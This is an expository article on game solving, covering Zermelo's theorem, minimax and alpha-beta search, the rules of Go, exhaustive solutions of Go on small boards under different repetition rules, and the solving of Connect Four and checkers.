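# Solving games by exhaustive search and playing them well without solving them: the example of Go

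## What it means to solve a game, and the rules of Go

A game is solved when someone has worked out what the result will be if neither player makes a mistake. Tic-tac-toe, for example, always ends in a draw when both players are careful. Computers have solved much larger games, including Connect Four and checkers, by searching possible sequences of moves until only one result remained. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. It is unsolved on its standard board of 19 by 19 lines, which allows far more sequences of moves than a computer could examine. Programs still play Go much better than the best people do, so playing a game well does not require solving it.

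### Games with a best achievable result

Chess, checkers and Go are finite deterministic games with open information. Two players with opposed interests take turns, nothing happens by chance, both players see every move, and the game must end after finitely many moves. Backgammon does not belong to this class because it uses dice, and poker does not because it has hidden cards.

A *position* is the state of the board plus anything else the rules depend on, such as whose turn it is. One move by one player is a *ply*. The *game tree* shows every possible sequence of moves from a starting position as branches, and its leaves are the finished games. The same position can appear in the tree many times, because different orders of moves can lead to it. The average number of legal moves in a position is the *branching factor*.

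A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's move in every position that player may face. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, write it as a list of functions, one for each turn, that take all the earlier moves as input and return the next one. The two players' strategies together determine every move of the game. The definition does not limit the length of a strategy or the time needed to look up a move in it.

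Whether a game is finite can depend on the details of its rules. Amir and Evstigneev count chess as finite because the pieces can be arranged on the board in only finitely many ways and the game ends in a draw when a position occurs for the third time. In tournaments, however, a player has to claim that draw, and *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes that people disagree about whether the rules of chess guarantee an end.

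In games that do end, one of the players has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, or else each player has a strategy that never loses. This result is now called Zermelo's theorem. If the rules exclude draws, one player can force a win. The usual proof works backward from the end of the game, a method called backward induction.

Each finished game is labelled with its result: White wins, Black wins, or draw. A position can be labelled once all its successors have labels. When it is White's turn, the position is a win for White if any successor is, because White can move there. If no successor is a win for White but at least one is a draw, the position is a draw. If every successor is a win for Black, so is the position. When it is Black's turn, the same rule applies with the colours exchanged.

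This labelling always reaches the starting position. If it stopped early, every unlabelled position would have an unlabelled successor, and the players could move from one to the next forever, which is impossible in a finite game. The starting position's label is the *game value*, the result when both sides play perfectly. *Perfect play* means always moving to a successor with the best label available. The same argument works for games that end in a score, where the labels are numbers. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) adds that the theorem holds even for infinitely large trees, as long as every line of play ends.

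Amir and Evstigneev have a shorter proof without labels. "White can force a win" means that there is a first move for White such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, and so on to the end, White wins. The negation swaps "there is" and "for every" and changes the ending to "White does not win". It is therefore that for every first move by White there is a reply by Black such that, and so on to the end, White does not win. This means that Black can force at least a draw, so either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. The same argument with the colours exchanged completes the proof. Unlike backward induction, which could be carried out given enough time, this proof does not produce any moves.

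The theorem is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but his 1913 paper did something rather different. Schwalbe and Walker translated it in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and concluded that most modern accounts of it are to some degree wrong. Zermelo assumed finitely many positions but no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever, which he counted as a draw. He used sets to define a winning position, and the three possible results follow from that definition. He was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a player who wins after passing through the same position twice could have played on the first visit as on the second, and won sooner. Dénes König, a Hungarian mathematician, objected in 1927 that the opponent need not play the same way on both visits. László Kalmár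 repaired the argument soon afterwards and also stated the three-way result clearly. Zermelo's paper does not use backward induction; Schwalbe and Walker trace its first use in a proof to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo left open the value of the starting position in chess, and remarked that with an exact answer chess would lose its character as a game.

### A game with a one-line strategy

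In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

We can solve this game by working backward from the end. A player who faces an empty table has lost, since the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can leave four and win.

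| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |
| Winning move | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none |

The pattern repeats every four counters, because no legal move leads from one multiple of four to another, while from any other number some legal move reaches a multiple of four. So multiples of four are lost for the player to move. With 21 counters, the first player wins by taking one, which leaves 20. Whenever the opponent then takes *k* counters, the first player takes 4 − *k*, so these replies reduce the pile to 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally 0.

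This game can run in 223,317 different ways, counted as sequences of moves, but they pass through only 42 positions: piles of 0 to 19 with either player to move, and the two opening piles of 21 and 20. The perfect strategy for all of them is to leave a multiple of four. Zermelo's theorem guarantees that a perfect strategy exists, but not that it can be stated so briefly. That is possible here because the win and loss labels follow a regular pattern. Without one, the shortest description of perfect play might have been the full table of positions and labels. Short rules therefore don't guarantee a short description of perfect play, and nobody has found a comparable regularity in chess or Go.

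### Minimax and alpha-beta search

When the results are numbers, the computer version of working backward is *minimax*. Call the players Max and Min, and let each leaf show the number of points by which Max wins. A position where Max moves gets the largest value among its successors, and a position where Min moves gets the smallest. Here is a tree two plies deep, in which Max has three moves and Min has three replies to each:

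| Max's move | Results of Min's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 6 | 5 |
| B | 2, 9, 8 | 2 |
| C | 3, 8, 6 | 3 |

Min answers each move with the lowest number in its row, so Max should choose A, and the tree has the value 5. Max can't get the 9 in row B, because Min would choose a lower number in that row.

Minimax evaluates all nine leaves. *Alpha-beta search* gets the same answer from five. It reads row A in full and finds that Max can be sure of 5. The first leaf in row B is a 2, so Min can hold Max to 2 or less there. That is already worse for Max than A, whatever the other two leaves are, so the search skips them. Row C begins with a 3, which is also less than 5, so the search skips the rest of that row too. In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best result Max can already be sure of, and beta is the best result Min can already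 be sure of. The program leaves a branch once it can no longer produce a result between the two.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. Suppose the program takes the rows in the order B, C, A and reads B as 9, 8, 2 and C as 8, 6, 3. Then it has to visit all nine leaves.

With a good order the saving is large, and there is an exact formula for the best case. If every position has *b* moves and the tree is *d* plies deep, minimax examines *b*^*d* leaves, and alpha-beta search at its best examines

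*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 4 that makes 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 leaves instead of 81. The standard reference is Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, though the Chessprogramming wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961.

The formula follows from what a proof of the tree's value must contain. To show that a tree is worth 5, one needs a strategy with which Max gets at least 5 and a strategy with which Min concedes at most 5. Max's strategy has one move at each of Max's turns but must cover all *b* replies at each of Min's, so its leaves multiply only on Min's plies, of which there are ⌊*d*/2⌋ if Max moves first. The leaves of Min's strategy likewise multiply only on Max's ⌈*d*/2⌉ plies. The two strategies share one leaf, reached when both players follow them, and the − 1 avoids counting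 it twice. Any search that establishes the value of such a tree must examine at least this many leaves.

At best, alpha-beta search roughly halves the exponent in the number of leaves examined, so a program can look about twice as deep for the same effort. With 40 moves in each position and a depth of four, the best case is 3,199 leaves, compared with 2,560,000 for a full search. The number of leaves still grows exponentially with depth.

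The best case also requires a program to try the best move first, before the search has found it, and in practice programs come close. A common method is to search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions that the programs had searched deeply and where they could cut off a branch, the first move they tried was enough to do so more than 90% of the time. Near the leaves, where programs do most of their searching, the figure was about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. These programs stopped at a fixed depth and estimated the values of the leaves, so they were choosing moves rather than proving results, but the cutting works the same way in both cases.

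### Transposition tables

A plain tree search repeats a lot of work. In the counter game, taking one and then two leaves the same pile, with the same player to move, as taking two and then one, but the tree has a separate branch for each order. A *transposition table* stores positions already searched. Before searching a position, the program checks the table and uses the stored value if there is a usable entry. Each entry must record whether its value is exact or only a limit, because alpha-beta search often establishes only that a value is, for example, "2 or less". When the values are estimates, the entry also records the depth of the search that produced them.

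How much this saves depends on the game. Plaat and colleagues found that a table made the smallest tree alpha-beta needs to search about 4 times smaller for chess at a depth of nine plies, and about 9 times smaller for checkers at fifteen. The reduction was smaller for Othello. A move in chess or checkers changes only a few squares, so the same moves in another order often produce the same position, whereas a move in Othello can turn over pieces across the board.

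Using the table makes a proved result very slightly less than certain, even if the program contains no mistakes. To save space, programs usually identify a position by a *hash*, a number computed from it, and two different positions may by accident have the same hash. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, Van der Werf and Winands (2009) estimated that with 500 billion different positions and effectively 88 binary digits for the hash, their program had about a 4 in 10,000 chance of confusing any two positions, which they accepted.

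### Three senses of "solved"

People mean different things when they say a game is solved. The usual definitions come from Allis's *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), which took two of the terms from Paul Colley and one from Donald Michie.

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** the value of the starting position is known.
- **Weakly solved:** a strategy is also known, for each player, that secures at least this value from the start.
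- **Strongly solved:** perfect play is known from every legal position, including those that no sensible player would reach.

The counter game is strongly solved because the multiples-of-four rule covers every pile. Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, is ultra-weakly solved at every board size because a short proof by contradiction shows that the first player can win, but not how.

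For weak and strong solutions, Allis requires that the strategy run on reasonable resources, by which he means a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because running alpha-beta search to the end of the game is a correct strategy. The condition is vague, as Allis admits, and its meaning changes as computers improve. But it is the most important part of the definition, because Zermelo's theorem already establishes that a strategy exists.

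A program that has weakly solved a game may still play it poorly. If the game is a draw, the program will never lose from the starting position, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder and settle for the draw. If the game is a win for the first player, the program may play any legal move when it moves second, because its strategy doesn't have to achieve anything better than a loss. Allis still counts a weakly solved game as solved, because such a program can't lose a match in which it plays both sides equally often. Programs that establish such results by search, using proofs instead of estimates at every leaf, are called *exact solvers*.

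### The rules of Go

Go originated in China more than 3,000 years ago. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) states its rules of play in a single paragraph. Stones are placed on the intersections of a grid, called points, and the standard board has 361 of them. The board starts empty and Black plays first. On each turn, a player either places one stone on an empty point or passes. Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed from the board. The game ends after two passes in a row.

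Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a *string*. An empty point next to a string is one of its *liberties*. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy string, the whole string comes off the board. The player removes enemy strings before checking for strings of their own that have no liberties, so a stone may be placed where it has none if it captures an enemy string. If it captures nothing, the move is suicide. Under Tromp and Farnebäck's rules, the player's own string is then removed, while Japanese rules forbid the move.

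Everything about life and death in Go follows from this capture rule. Here is the top left corner of a board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points:

```
. X . X O
X X X X O
O O O O .
```

Black's six stones form one string whose only two liberties are the holes inside it. White cannot play in the corner hole, because the stone would have no liberty and would capture nothing while Black still has the other hole. White cannot play in the other hole for the same reason. To capture the string, White would have to fill both holes at once, so it is safe even if Black passes for the rest of the game. Such holes are called *eyes*, and stones with two of them are alive. If Black filled the right-hand eye, the string would have only one liberty left, and White could play in the corner and remove all seven stones.

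Stones can also survive without two eyes, in a standoff called *seki*. The next diagram shows part of the top edge, where the outermost stones of both colours belong to groups that are alive:

```
O X . O X
O X . O X
O X X O X
O O O X X
```

The four black stones in the middle and the three white ones beside them have the same two liberties. If Black plays on one, Black's string has only the other left, and White plays there and captures it. If White plays first, Black captures the white string in the same way. Neither player wants to move there, and the rules allow passing, so both strings stay on the board to the end of the game.

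Captures can also lead to repetition:

```
. X O .
X O . O
. X O .
```

Black plays on the empty point in the middle row and captures the white stone to its left. Black's new stone now has one liberty, the point where the white stone stood. If White played there at once, White would capture the new stone and restore the previous position. This is a *ko*, and the basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White must first play elsewhere. Longer cycles are possible, and some rule sets exclude them with *superko*, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Tromp and Farnebäck distinguish a version that forbids repeating an arrangement of stones regardless of whose turn it is from one that forbids it only if the same player is to move.

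Superko makes Go finite by forbidding repeated arrangements of stones. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, every game must end, and Zermelo's theorem applies. But the legal moves now depend on which arrangements have occurred before, so a full description of a position includes the history of the game. A transposition table that stores only the stones and the turn may return a value that was right for a different history. According to van der Werf and Winands, most Go programmers leave the history out and accept the rare errors. Their own solver did not use superko, and scored long cycles as ties if both sides lost equally many stones.

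Under *area scoring*, the Chinese method, a player's score is the number of points that the player's stones occupy or surround. Japanese rules use *territory scoring*, which counts surrounded points plus captured stones. The two methods rarely differ by more than one point, though they may differ by one in about half of all games. Programmers prefer area scoring because the official Japanese texts contain ambiguities that are very hard to turn into code. Under area scoring, the two players' totals add up to 361 unless some points are neutral, like the shared liberties in a seki, so Black can normally win by 1 point (181 to 180) or by 3 (182 to 179) but not by 2.

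Since moving first is an advantage, White receives extra points, called *komi*, often 7½ under Chinese rules. The half point rules out a tie. With a komi of 7½, Black needs at least 185 points to White's 176 to win, and by Zermelo's theorem either Black or White can force a win. Without komi, the value of the game is the margin in points under perfect play, and a komi equal to that margin would make perfect play end in a tie.

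## Go on small boards: solved by exhaustive search

The rules of Go are the same on a board of any size, so people who want exact results can study smaller boards. Programs have found the result of perfect play on every square board up to 5×5 and on most rectangular boards of up to 30 points. Most of the difficulties of solving Go arise even on the 2×2 board, which is too small for a real game.

### Three numbers for the 2×2 board

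Each of the four points on a 2×2 board can be empty, black or white, which makes 3^4 = 81 arrangements of stones. Sixteen are illegal because the board is full, so no string has a liberty. Eight more are illegal because only one point is empty and the stone diagonally opposite it has enemy stones on both sides, so it has no liberty. The other 57 arrangements are legal.

These 57 arrangements allow 386,356,909,593 different games under *positional superko*, which forbids repeating an arrangement regardless of whose turn it is. Tromp and Farnebäck draw each arrangement as a dot and each possible move as an arrow between dots. A game is a path that starts at the empty board and never visits a dot twice. Either player may pass, so the colours need not alternate along the path. On average about 3.4 arrows leave each dot, and the choices multiply at every step. The 2×3 board has only 489 legal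 arrangements but an estimated 10^86 games.

Van der Werf and Winands report that their program MIGOS, short for "Mini Go Solver", solves the 2×2 board in 391 node visits to prove that Black can get at least a tie and 350 to prove that White can too. Each time the search arrives at a position counts as a node visit, including repeats. There are more visits than arrangements of stones because a position also includes whose turn it is, any ko ban and the number of passes, and because the program restarts each time it searches one ply deeper. It still makes far fewer visits than there are possible games, since it reuses results and skips branches.

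MIGOS uses the basic ko rule instead of superko, and counts balanced long cycles as ties. Here is such a cycle, with Black as X and each board numbered by the move that produced it:

```
 1      2      3      4      5      6      7
X .    X .    X X    . .    X .    . O    X .
. .    . O    . O    O O    O O    O O    . .
```

Move 4 captures two black stones, move 6 captures one, and move 7 captures three white ones. The board is then the same as after move 1, and each side has lost three stones. MIGOS counts this as a tie, but superko forbids move 7. Van der Werf and Winands note that on 2×2 either player can avoid losing by forcing a balanced cycle. Superko forbids such cycles. The 2×2 board is one of only two for which Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found that switching to superko changes a score previously established under basic ko.

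### How MIGOS proves a score

*Solving Go on small boards* (van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, 2003) introduced the program MIGOS and solved all square boards up to 5×5. Van der Werf and Winands extended the work to rectangular boards in 2009 with an improved version. The program runs an alpha-beta search with a transposition table repeatedly, one ply deeper each time. If a line of play reaches the depth limit before its outcome is certain, the program uses an estimate. It keeps deepening the search until the result no longer depends on estimates.

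A position has up to eight equivalent versions under rotation and reflection on a square board, and up to four on a rectangular one. The program can treat equivalent versions as a single position, which on rectangular boards cuts the number of positions to little more than a quarter.

MIGOS also uses a method that David Benson published in 1976 to find strings that can't be captured even if their owner passes on every turn, such as a string with two secure eyes. The program then looks for areas around these strings in which the opponent can't make a living group. Suppose it finds that 15 points of a 5×5 board certainly belong to Black. White can get at most 10, so Black wins by at least 5, and if that is enough to settle the question, the search can stop. Otherwise the program can still use the bound to narrow the gap between alpha and beta. It can also ignore most moves inside the secured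 area. Without such a test, the search would have to continue until all the dead stones had been captured.

Proving an exact score usually takes two searches. On the 4×6 board, Black wins by 8 points with perfect play. MIGOS proves the lower bound by showing that Black still wins when White gets a komi just below 8, and the upper bound by showing that White wins when the komi is just above 8. The first search took 3.1 billion node visits and the second took 13.2 billion. When Black can take the entire board, one search is enough, because no score can be higher.

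MIGOS solved the 5×5 board with 603 million node visits, although the board has about 690 times as many legal arrangements (414 billion). It could skip most of them because it only needed a strategy from the empty board, which makes this a weak solution.

A strong solution covers every position. Lin (2018), in *Memory efficient algorithms and implementations for solving small-board-sized Go*, strongly solved boards up to 2×11, 3×7 and 4×5 by working backward from finished games. Positions that the method never labels as won or lost are draws, because neither player can force an ending better than endless repetition. The 3×7 board required a table of 2.7 billion positions, even with symmetrical ones merged, whereas MIGOS solved it weakly with 356 million visits to positions. The 2×11 board took Lin's program 32.6 days.

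### Why repetition makes stored results unsafe

Under superko, the same stones with the same player to move can have different values, depending on which boards came earlier in the game. In board 6 of the cycle above, White has three stones and Black is to move. Superko forbids Black from capturing them all by playing in the empty corner, because that would recreate board 1. Black has no other move and must pass. White then passes too and wins with all four points.

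Now suppose Black had passed three times while White filled the top right, bottom right and bottom left corners, in that order. The stones are the same and it is again Black's turn, but no earlier board in this game had a lone black stone. Black can therefore capture all three white stones without repeating a board, and then wins. If White answers next to the black stone, Black captures the new stone and gets the entire board. If White answers in the opposite corner, Black plays at the bottom left, and White's only capture would recreate an earlier board. Both players then pass, and Black wins by a point. If White passes instead of placing a stone, Black can pass too and get the entire board.

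A transposition table that ignores the history would not distinguish between these two games. This is the *graph-history interaction problem*, which Murray Campbell described in 1985. A program can avoid it by storing the full set of earlier boards with every result, but then it can rarely reuse a result. According to Kharma and Schintke, MIGOS solved 4×4 in 3.3 seconds with basic ko but took 1.1 hours with the version of superko that takes into account whose turn it is.

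Van der Werf and Winands avoided most of this overhead through their choice of rules. Under these rules, the table normally has to store only a few facts besides the stones, such as whose turn it is, the ko ban and recent passes. Some boards still needed extra care. On 1×12, for example, the program ran into a 38-ply cycle that began at depth 54.

Kharma and Schintke found a way to reuse results under superko itself. A proof that one player wins contains a move for the winner at each of the winner's turns and every legal reply by the loser. The proof fails if a different history forbids one of the winner's moves, and it is incomplete if that history allows the loser a move that was illegal before. It still holds if the history only takes moves away from the loser. Their solver, Sanko, therefore reuses a proof only if the winner never has to recreate a board that has already occurred. If a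 proof depends on a ban against the loser, Sanko reuses it only when the history is exactly the same. Sanko also runs a further check on areas it has declared safe without search.

In the 2×2 example, neither result can transfer to the other game, because White's win after the cycle depends on a ban against Black, and Black's win after the three passes needs a capture that the cycle makes illegal. Elsewhere most proofs can transfer. On 3×7, Sanko needed 112 million expansions with the transfer rule and 664 billion without it, for the same score. Each expansion generates and checks the moves in a position.

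### Scores without an evident pattern

These are some of MIGOS's results. Where there are two numbers, they belong to the lower and upper bounds.

| Board | Black wins by | Node visits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 2,610 | 2 milliseconds |
| 4×4 | 2 | 695,000 and 826,000 | 1.1 and 1.7 seconds |
| 4×5 | 20 | 20.3 million | 30 seconds |
| 3×7 | 21 | 356 million | 7.9 minutes |
| 5×5 | 25 | 603 million | 14.3 minutes |
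| 4×6 | 8 | 3.1 and 13.2 billion | 1.3 and 5.4 hours |
| 3×8 | 24 | 120 billion | 1.9 days |
| 4×7 | 28 | 363 billion | 10.6 days |
| 5×6 | 4 | 214 billion for the lower bound | 4.5 days for the lower bound |

Most of the running times are for a single processor of the period. Computing the upper bound for 5×6 was too much for one machine, so van der Werf and Winands divided the work by hand among several. The work depends on a board's shape as well as its number of points. Long, narrow boards are generally harder than nearly square ones, and 3×8 took about 200 times as many visits as 5×5 despite having one point fewer.

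The next table arranges the scores by the board's dimensions. Bold numbers mean that Black takes the whole board. The score for 3×10 comes from Kharma and Schintke's work under superko; a two-month search by MIGOS had shown only that Black wins by at least 6.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | 0 | **8** | **10** | **12** | **14** | **16** | **18** | 4 |
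| **3** | 0 | **9** | 4 | **15** | **18** | **21** | **24** | 5 | 8 |
| **4** | **8** | 4 | 2 | **20** | 8 | **28** | | | |
| **5** | **10** | **15** | **20** | **25** | 4 | | | | |

The large jumps depend on whether White can keep any stones alive. Black gets every point if White can't, and otherwise the margin is usually small. On a board three points wide, adding a ninth column gives White enough room to live, and Black's margin falls from 24 to 5. But under MIGOS's rules, adding a column to the 4×6 board raises the margin from 8 to 28. White never wins on any of these boards, and a general argument proves that the same is true of every board without komi.

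The solved boards show only limited regularities. On every solved board at least two points wide, the best opening move is in or next to the centre, but this gives no information about the moves that follow. Under superko, the score on the 1×16 board is 1, which breaks the pattern of 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 2 on the boards from 1×9 to 1×15. Continuing that pattern would have given 2. Sanko needed 475 billion expansions to prove that the score is no higher than 1.

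The repetition rule can also affect whether a regularity exists. Lin counts every cycle longer than a basic ko as a draw, even if one side loses more stones than the other. Under that rule, all the single-row boards from 5 to 20 points are draws, and Lin proved that a simple strategy achieves the best result. So irregular scores make a short description of good play less likely but don't rule one out, though nobody has found one for the wider boards. Lin's repetition rule is probably also why Lin found that Black wins by only 1 on 4×4, instead of by 2.

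### What human experts missed

People had analysed several of these boards before computers solved them. Ted Drange published scores in 2002, as did van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck. Van der Werf and Winands found four boards with wrong answers:

| Board | Published human answer | MIGOS |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 |

Van der Werf went through the differences with Drange by email, and they found the human errors. On 4×6, the analysts had missed Black's fifth move, on the edge of the board. Two of the alternatives win by only 2 points, and one more mistake leads to an unusual seki and a win by 1 point, which was the published answer. On 4×7, they had missed a similar seventh move, without which White can live. On 5×6, they had rejected the right fifth move, most likely because they didn't see the seventh move that makes it work.

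On 3×7 the analysts had not looked far enough ahead. MIGOS also finds a 5-point win at first, at a depth of 23 plies, but at depth 39 it finds that Black can win the entire board. It finds no improvement in between, such as a win by 7 or 9 points, so someone who had read every line correctly to depth 30 would still have had good reason to believe that Black wins by only 5.

The line is longer than the number of points on the board because captures make room for new stones. Its exact length depends partly on how early MIGOS can recognize safe stones, and a program with better recognition might stop sooner. But the difficulty comes from the game, because Go's rules are short and players must work out for themselves how captures interact. In the counter game, players need only the multiples-of-four rule. On 3×7, an early move can be right because of captures more than thirty plies later, and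 the experts knew no general principle that would have shown them this.

### A full-board win that disappears under superko

The human analysts were wrong about the 4×7 board under the rules MIGOS used. MIGOS's result, a 28-point win for Black, does not hold under superko, where Kharma and Schintke proved that Black wins by 12 points.

To find out why, they replayed the 31 moves that van der Werf and Winands had published as perfect play. All of them are legal under superko. But after Black's 25th move, White has a better reply than the published one, which limits Black to a 3-point win in that line. If Black tries to capture White's large group anyway, White captures a stone in a ko. Black can't recapture because that would recreate an earlier board, and any other stone it plays leaves its own group with a single liberty. So Black passes, White passes, and the game ends with White's group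 still on the board. Go players call this *moonshine life*. Under MIGOS's rules, a pass lifts the ko ban and the game continues long enough for Black to recapture and take everything.

Van der Werf and Winands warned that Black could fall into the same trap on 3×7 with a careless 31st move, but there Black can choose another move and still win all 21 points. Black has no such alternative on 4×7. Each of the two scores is correct under its own repetition rule, so a solved score should always be reported with the rule used.

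Sanko's superko scores agree with MIGOS's on every board that both programs solved, except 2×2 and 4×7. This is useful evidence for the older results because nobody outside the original project could rerun them. Kharma and Schintke found no public copy of MIGOS, and its developers published only selected lines of play. Sanko's code and the commands for every run are public, but the code does not produce a proof that a separate program could check.

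Superko also makes some strange moves necessary. In a proof that Black wins by at least 2 points on 1×12, Black fills one of its own eyes at move 31 and immediately loses three stones. This sacrifice would be pointless under basic ko, but under superko it changes which positions can occur later, and Black can't win by that margin without it.

### The unsolved 6×6 board

The next square board after 5×6 is 6×6, with 36 points. Extrapolating from their results in 2009, van der Werf and Winands estimated that MIGOS would need a few years to solve it on the hardware of the time, but warned that it could take 100 times as long. They still expected similar programs to solve it within five years. As of December 2026, nobody has proved the score of 6×6 Go.

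They also observed that programs based on sampling already seemed to play nearly perfectly on 6×6. This isn't a proof, because a proof must include a reply to every move the opponent could make, even the bad ones. The 6×6 board has 6.3 × 10^16 legal arrangements, about 670 times as many as 5×6.

A group at the University of Alberta has been trying to shorten the search by recognizing earlier that a game is decided. With a komi of 3.5, Black needs 20 of the 36 points, so a search can stop once 20 points are certain. *Improving Search in Go Using Bounded Static Safety* (Randall, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that counts more points as certain than Benson's does, because it assumes that the owner answers the opponent's moves instead of always passing. For example, if a safe black string borders several empty points, Black can connect new stones to it whenever it is Black's turn.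 Without searching, the program calculates how many points Black gets this way against White's best replies. In one example, this raises Black's guaranteed points from 14 to 22.

The group tested the method on 600 games on the 6×6 board. A strong program chose one side's moves and the other side moved at random, to imitate the mix of good and bad moves in a proof. Their method identified the winner after 27.3 moves on average, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method and 42.7 for Benson's. When they combined each method with 30 seconds of search, the averages fell to 14.9, 16.4 and 17.8. The positions that make 6×6 difficult still come earlier in the game than this.

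These methods also fail to recognize stones in seki as safe. *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)* (Müller, 2024) gives a 4×4 example that a person can see is seki at a glance, but the Alberta program had to search six plies and evaluate 438 positions to reach the same conclusion. Programs can recognize some kinds of seki once stones fully enclose the area, but on a small board that often happens too late to save much searching. Müller outlined a method for open areas, but the group had not yet implemented it.

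Progress on the search itself has been faster. *Expected Work Search* (2024), also from the Alberta group, combines estimates of who is winning and how long the proof will be. It gave the first solution of 5×5 under positional superko, in 5.25 hours with six processes. Sanko solves the same problem in 16 minutes with six threads, partly because of better hardware. It also confirmed the 4-point score for 5×6 in less than 19 hours on a machine with 192 threads.

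At these speeds, 6×6 is closer to being solved than it was in 2009, but Sanko's search grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. The 6×6 board has six more points than 5×6, which makes it roughly 100 to 1,000 times harder to solve. Kharma and Schintke estimate that it would take at least 10^14 expansions, or about 50 days on their machine. At the upper end of the same trend, it would take about two years. They consider 6×6 out of reach without a qualitative advance.

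## Connect Four, checkers and Othello: full-size games solved by search

Even 6×6 Go remains unsolved, but programs have solved some other games at full size. Connect Four now has a complete table of its positions. Programs have also proved that perfect play in checkers and Othello ends in a draw, although they searched only a tiny share of the positions.

### Connect Four: a table of every position

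In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to get four in a line wins. If the grid fills up without a line of four, the game is a draw.

James Allen solved Connect Four in 1988 by describing winning strategies for the first player. Allis published an independent solution 15 days later, using a program built on knowledge of the game. In 1995 John Tromp, who later worked on the combinatorics of Go, stored the result of every position that can arise after eight plies. A search could solve any later position in seconds, so this was in effect a strong solution.

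Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a table of all 4,531,985,219,092 Connect Four positions, something that had seemed out of reach. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, less than a sixth of a bit per position, even though each position has three possible results. It is this small because it uses *binary decision diagrams*, each of which describes a whole set of positions, instead of listing positions one by one.

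Böck writes a position as 50 binary digits, seven for each column and one for whose turn it is. In each column, the highest 1 marks the lowest free cell. Below it, each 1 is a disc of the first player and each 0 is a disc of the second. For example, a column that reads 0001011 from top to bottom contains two of the first player's discs with one of the second player's on top. The seventh digit leaves room for the marker when the column is full.

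A binary decision diagram is a chart of questions about these digits, asked in a fixed order. Each question has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". If two parts of the chart are identical, the program keeps one and leads both paths to it. It also drops any question whose answer makes no difference.

The set of all strings of 50 binary digits that contain an even number of 1s has 2^49 members, or about 563 trillion. A diagram for this set needs only 99 questions, one for the first digit and two for each of the others, because all that matters at any point in the string is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Sets of Connect Four positions are less regular, but a diagram with 59,853,336 questions covers all 4.5 trillion positions, or about 76,000 per question.

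The size of a diagram depends heavily on how the digits represent the board. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann, who pioneered this approach, used two digits per cell and proved that with this encoding the diagrams grow exponentially with the shorter side of the board. In 2014 they and a colleague estimated that a mixture of diagrams and ordinary search would need 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes of memory. Böck's program succeeded with his shorter encoding but ran out of memory with the old one.

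The program solves the game in two passes. In the forward pass, it starts with the empty board and computes the set of all positions after one ply, then after two, and so on up to 42. At each step it applies the legal moves to the whole set at once, leaving out finished games. In the backward pass, it labels the positions as wins, draws or losses by the backward induction used to prove Zermelo's theorem, again a whole set at a time. It stores only the wins and losses, since every other position must be a draw.

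The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. It confirmed that the first player wins only by starting in the centre column. Of the other six opening moves, two lead to a draw and four lose. The table doesn't show how long a win takes, so Böck added an alpha-beta search. Using the table, the search found in 9.2 seconds that the first player wins on ply 41, one move before the board would be full. Without the table, the same search took 128 seconds.

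Proving who wins takes far fewer positions than this. Takizawa (2024, revised 2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, ran an alpha-beta search that looked up every move's value in a strong solution so that it always tried a best move first. The search proved the result after visiting 96,450,672 positions, about one in 47,000. A solver that had to guess the best moves would need to visit more.

### Checkers: one good move against every reply

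In checkers, or draughts, each player starts with 12 pieces on an 8×8 board. Pieces move diagonally forward by one square, and kings can also move backward. A player captures by jumping over an enemy piece, and must capture if possible. There are about 5×10^20 positions, including many that can't arise in a game, such as most of those with 12 kings on each side.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a weak solution showing that checkers is a draw, as grandmasters had expected for decades. The proof had to deal with only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-ply openings, which illustrates how a weak solution saves work.

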